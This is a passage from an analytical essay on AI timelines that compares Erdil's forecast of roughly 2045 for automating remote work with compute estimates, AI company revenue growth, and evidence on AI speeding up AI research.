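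The $20 trillion threshold also assumes that buyers would spend as much on chips as they now spend on wages. If AI could do the work for a tenth of the cost, $2 trillion would be enough, and chip spending that doubled every year from $100 billion would reach that in a little over four years.

Erdil answers that AI won't be cheap at first, because its advantage over people shrinks as it takes on work that human brains do well. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of research that OpenAI's Deep Research tool does. In early 2025 the industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-sized unit of computing power, which is roughly the same as world output per person. That figure had not grown since ChatGPT came out, and Erdil expected it to stay flat, or even fall, until the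 end of the decade.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing probably more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Its annualised revenue grew more than threefold that quarter, while its spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, or 1.4-fold a quarter. One quarter at one company doesn't show what the whole industry will earn, but it goes against the pattern Erdil relied on.

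Erdil supports the date with a second calculation, which compares computing power with human brains. If a brain performs the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP a second, all human brains together perform about 1e25. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4e21, equivalent to four million brains. Erdil expects a dollar to buy about 3e20 FLOP in 20 years. Annual spending of $10 trillion would then provide 1e26 FLOP a second, ten times the human total.

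That result also depends on how fast computing power grows. The chips of 2024 fall short of the human total by a factor of 2,500. If installed computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI has measured, it closes that gap in about eight years, by early 2033. At 1.5-fold a year it takes 19 years, which puts the crossing close to Erdil's date. Remote workers are only a fraction of humanity, so replacing them should take less computing power than matching every brain on Earth.

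### Why low revenue is weak evidence

The simplest reply to Erdil is that the forecasts are about what AI could do, and revenue only reflects what it already does. Davidson expected slow adoption to matter less in AI research and chip production than in public-facing work, so AI could become far more capable while most of the economy still made little use of it. Davidson even thought it plausible that AI able to overpower humanity would arrive before AI was actually adding $10 trillion a year to output.

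This reply works better for someone who expects a sudden transition soon than for someone who puts 20 percent automation at the start of 2025. The definition of "readily" allows companies only a year to reorganise, and nearly two have passed since then. If AI could have done $10 trillion of work a year throughout that period, more companies should by now have found reorganising worth the effort. Anthropic's revenue of $30 billion was only 0.3 percent of that sum. Slow adoption can explain part of the difference, but the low revenue is still some evidence against such an early date for 20 percent automation.

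Erdil's critics can also point out that a small number growing fast doesn't stay small. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 330-fold from its spring 2026 level to reach $10 trillion a year:

| Yearly growth of revenue | Date of $10 trillion a year |
|---|---|
| 10 times | autumn 2028 |
| 5 times | late 2029 |
| 2 times | summer 2034 |

The first rate is Anthropic's record over several years. The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow soon, and its central estimate of the current rate is five to seven times. No company has ever earned close to $10 trillion, so the table only shows how quickly such growth compounds. Erdil had accounted for this, since the seven-to-eight-year date comes from steady compounding. The disagreement is about whether growth will slow, which we can't determine from present revenue.

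Forecasters have erred before by relying on what automation could do at the time. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of Frey and Osborne, who predicted in 2013 that automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency in advance. Systems that learn from large amounts of text and images proved that prediction wrong. A forecaster who uses AI's present failures to predict its failures in ten years could make the same mistake.

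Erdil, who has since left Epoch AI, does not appear to have published a newer date. Erdil's forecasts also extended past the automation of remote work. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median for when US economic growth would exceed 5 percent a year was about 2055 to 2060.

### Whether faster AI research answers the sceptics

Erdil doubted that AI could speed up its own development enough to bring these dates forward, because a researcher's job is messy, experiments need computing power, and many new algorithms help only at large scale. Erdil therefore gave about a 10 percent chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while computing power no more than doubled.

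METR's November estimate is a partial answer. In an earlier version of the same post, Davidson argued that if extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace, a shortage of computing power can't be as strict a limit as some economists believe. The shortage could still become that strict later. This also doesn't refute Erdil's point about algorithms that help only at large scale.

Others doubt that AI caused the speed-up. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, pointed out in November 2026 that OpenAI's models had begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the faster pace is real, but it isn't evidence that AI is doing much of the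 research, and forecasters shouldn't expect further acceleration on that basis.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) offers another explanation, that Anthropic had more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but grew less comfortable with them within weeks. Tadepalli also argues that even a correct estimate does not cover the step from automating AI research to automating everything else. People who expect that step to take a long time usually think AI will lack data from other fields, a question METR did not study.

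Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws on data from inside AI companies. Forecasters often use test scores to estimate how long a task AI can complete. At 80 percent reliability, the estimated tasks are 33 times as long as those AI handles at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. If the length of task AI handles at work doubled every four months, as it does in tests, it would lag the test results by about 20 months. But Naam found that the gap grew between June and October, so the lag could be longer. The company data are better evidence than revenue because AI companies have strong reasons to adopt their own tools quickly.

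The recent record favours forecasters who did not push their dates back. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short test, and it provides little evidence about the last and hardest tasks to automate.

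The next year or two should test Erdil's view more directly than Tadepalli's. Tadepalli can accept automated AI research in 2027 and still expect other work to take much longer. Erdil can't do so as easily, having expected AI research to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. If AI takes over all AI research before 2030, Erdil's main reason for a date around 2045 will have proved wrong.
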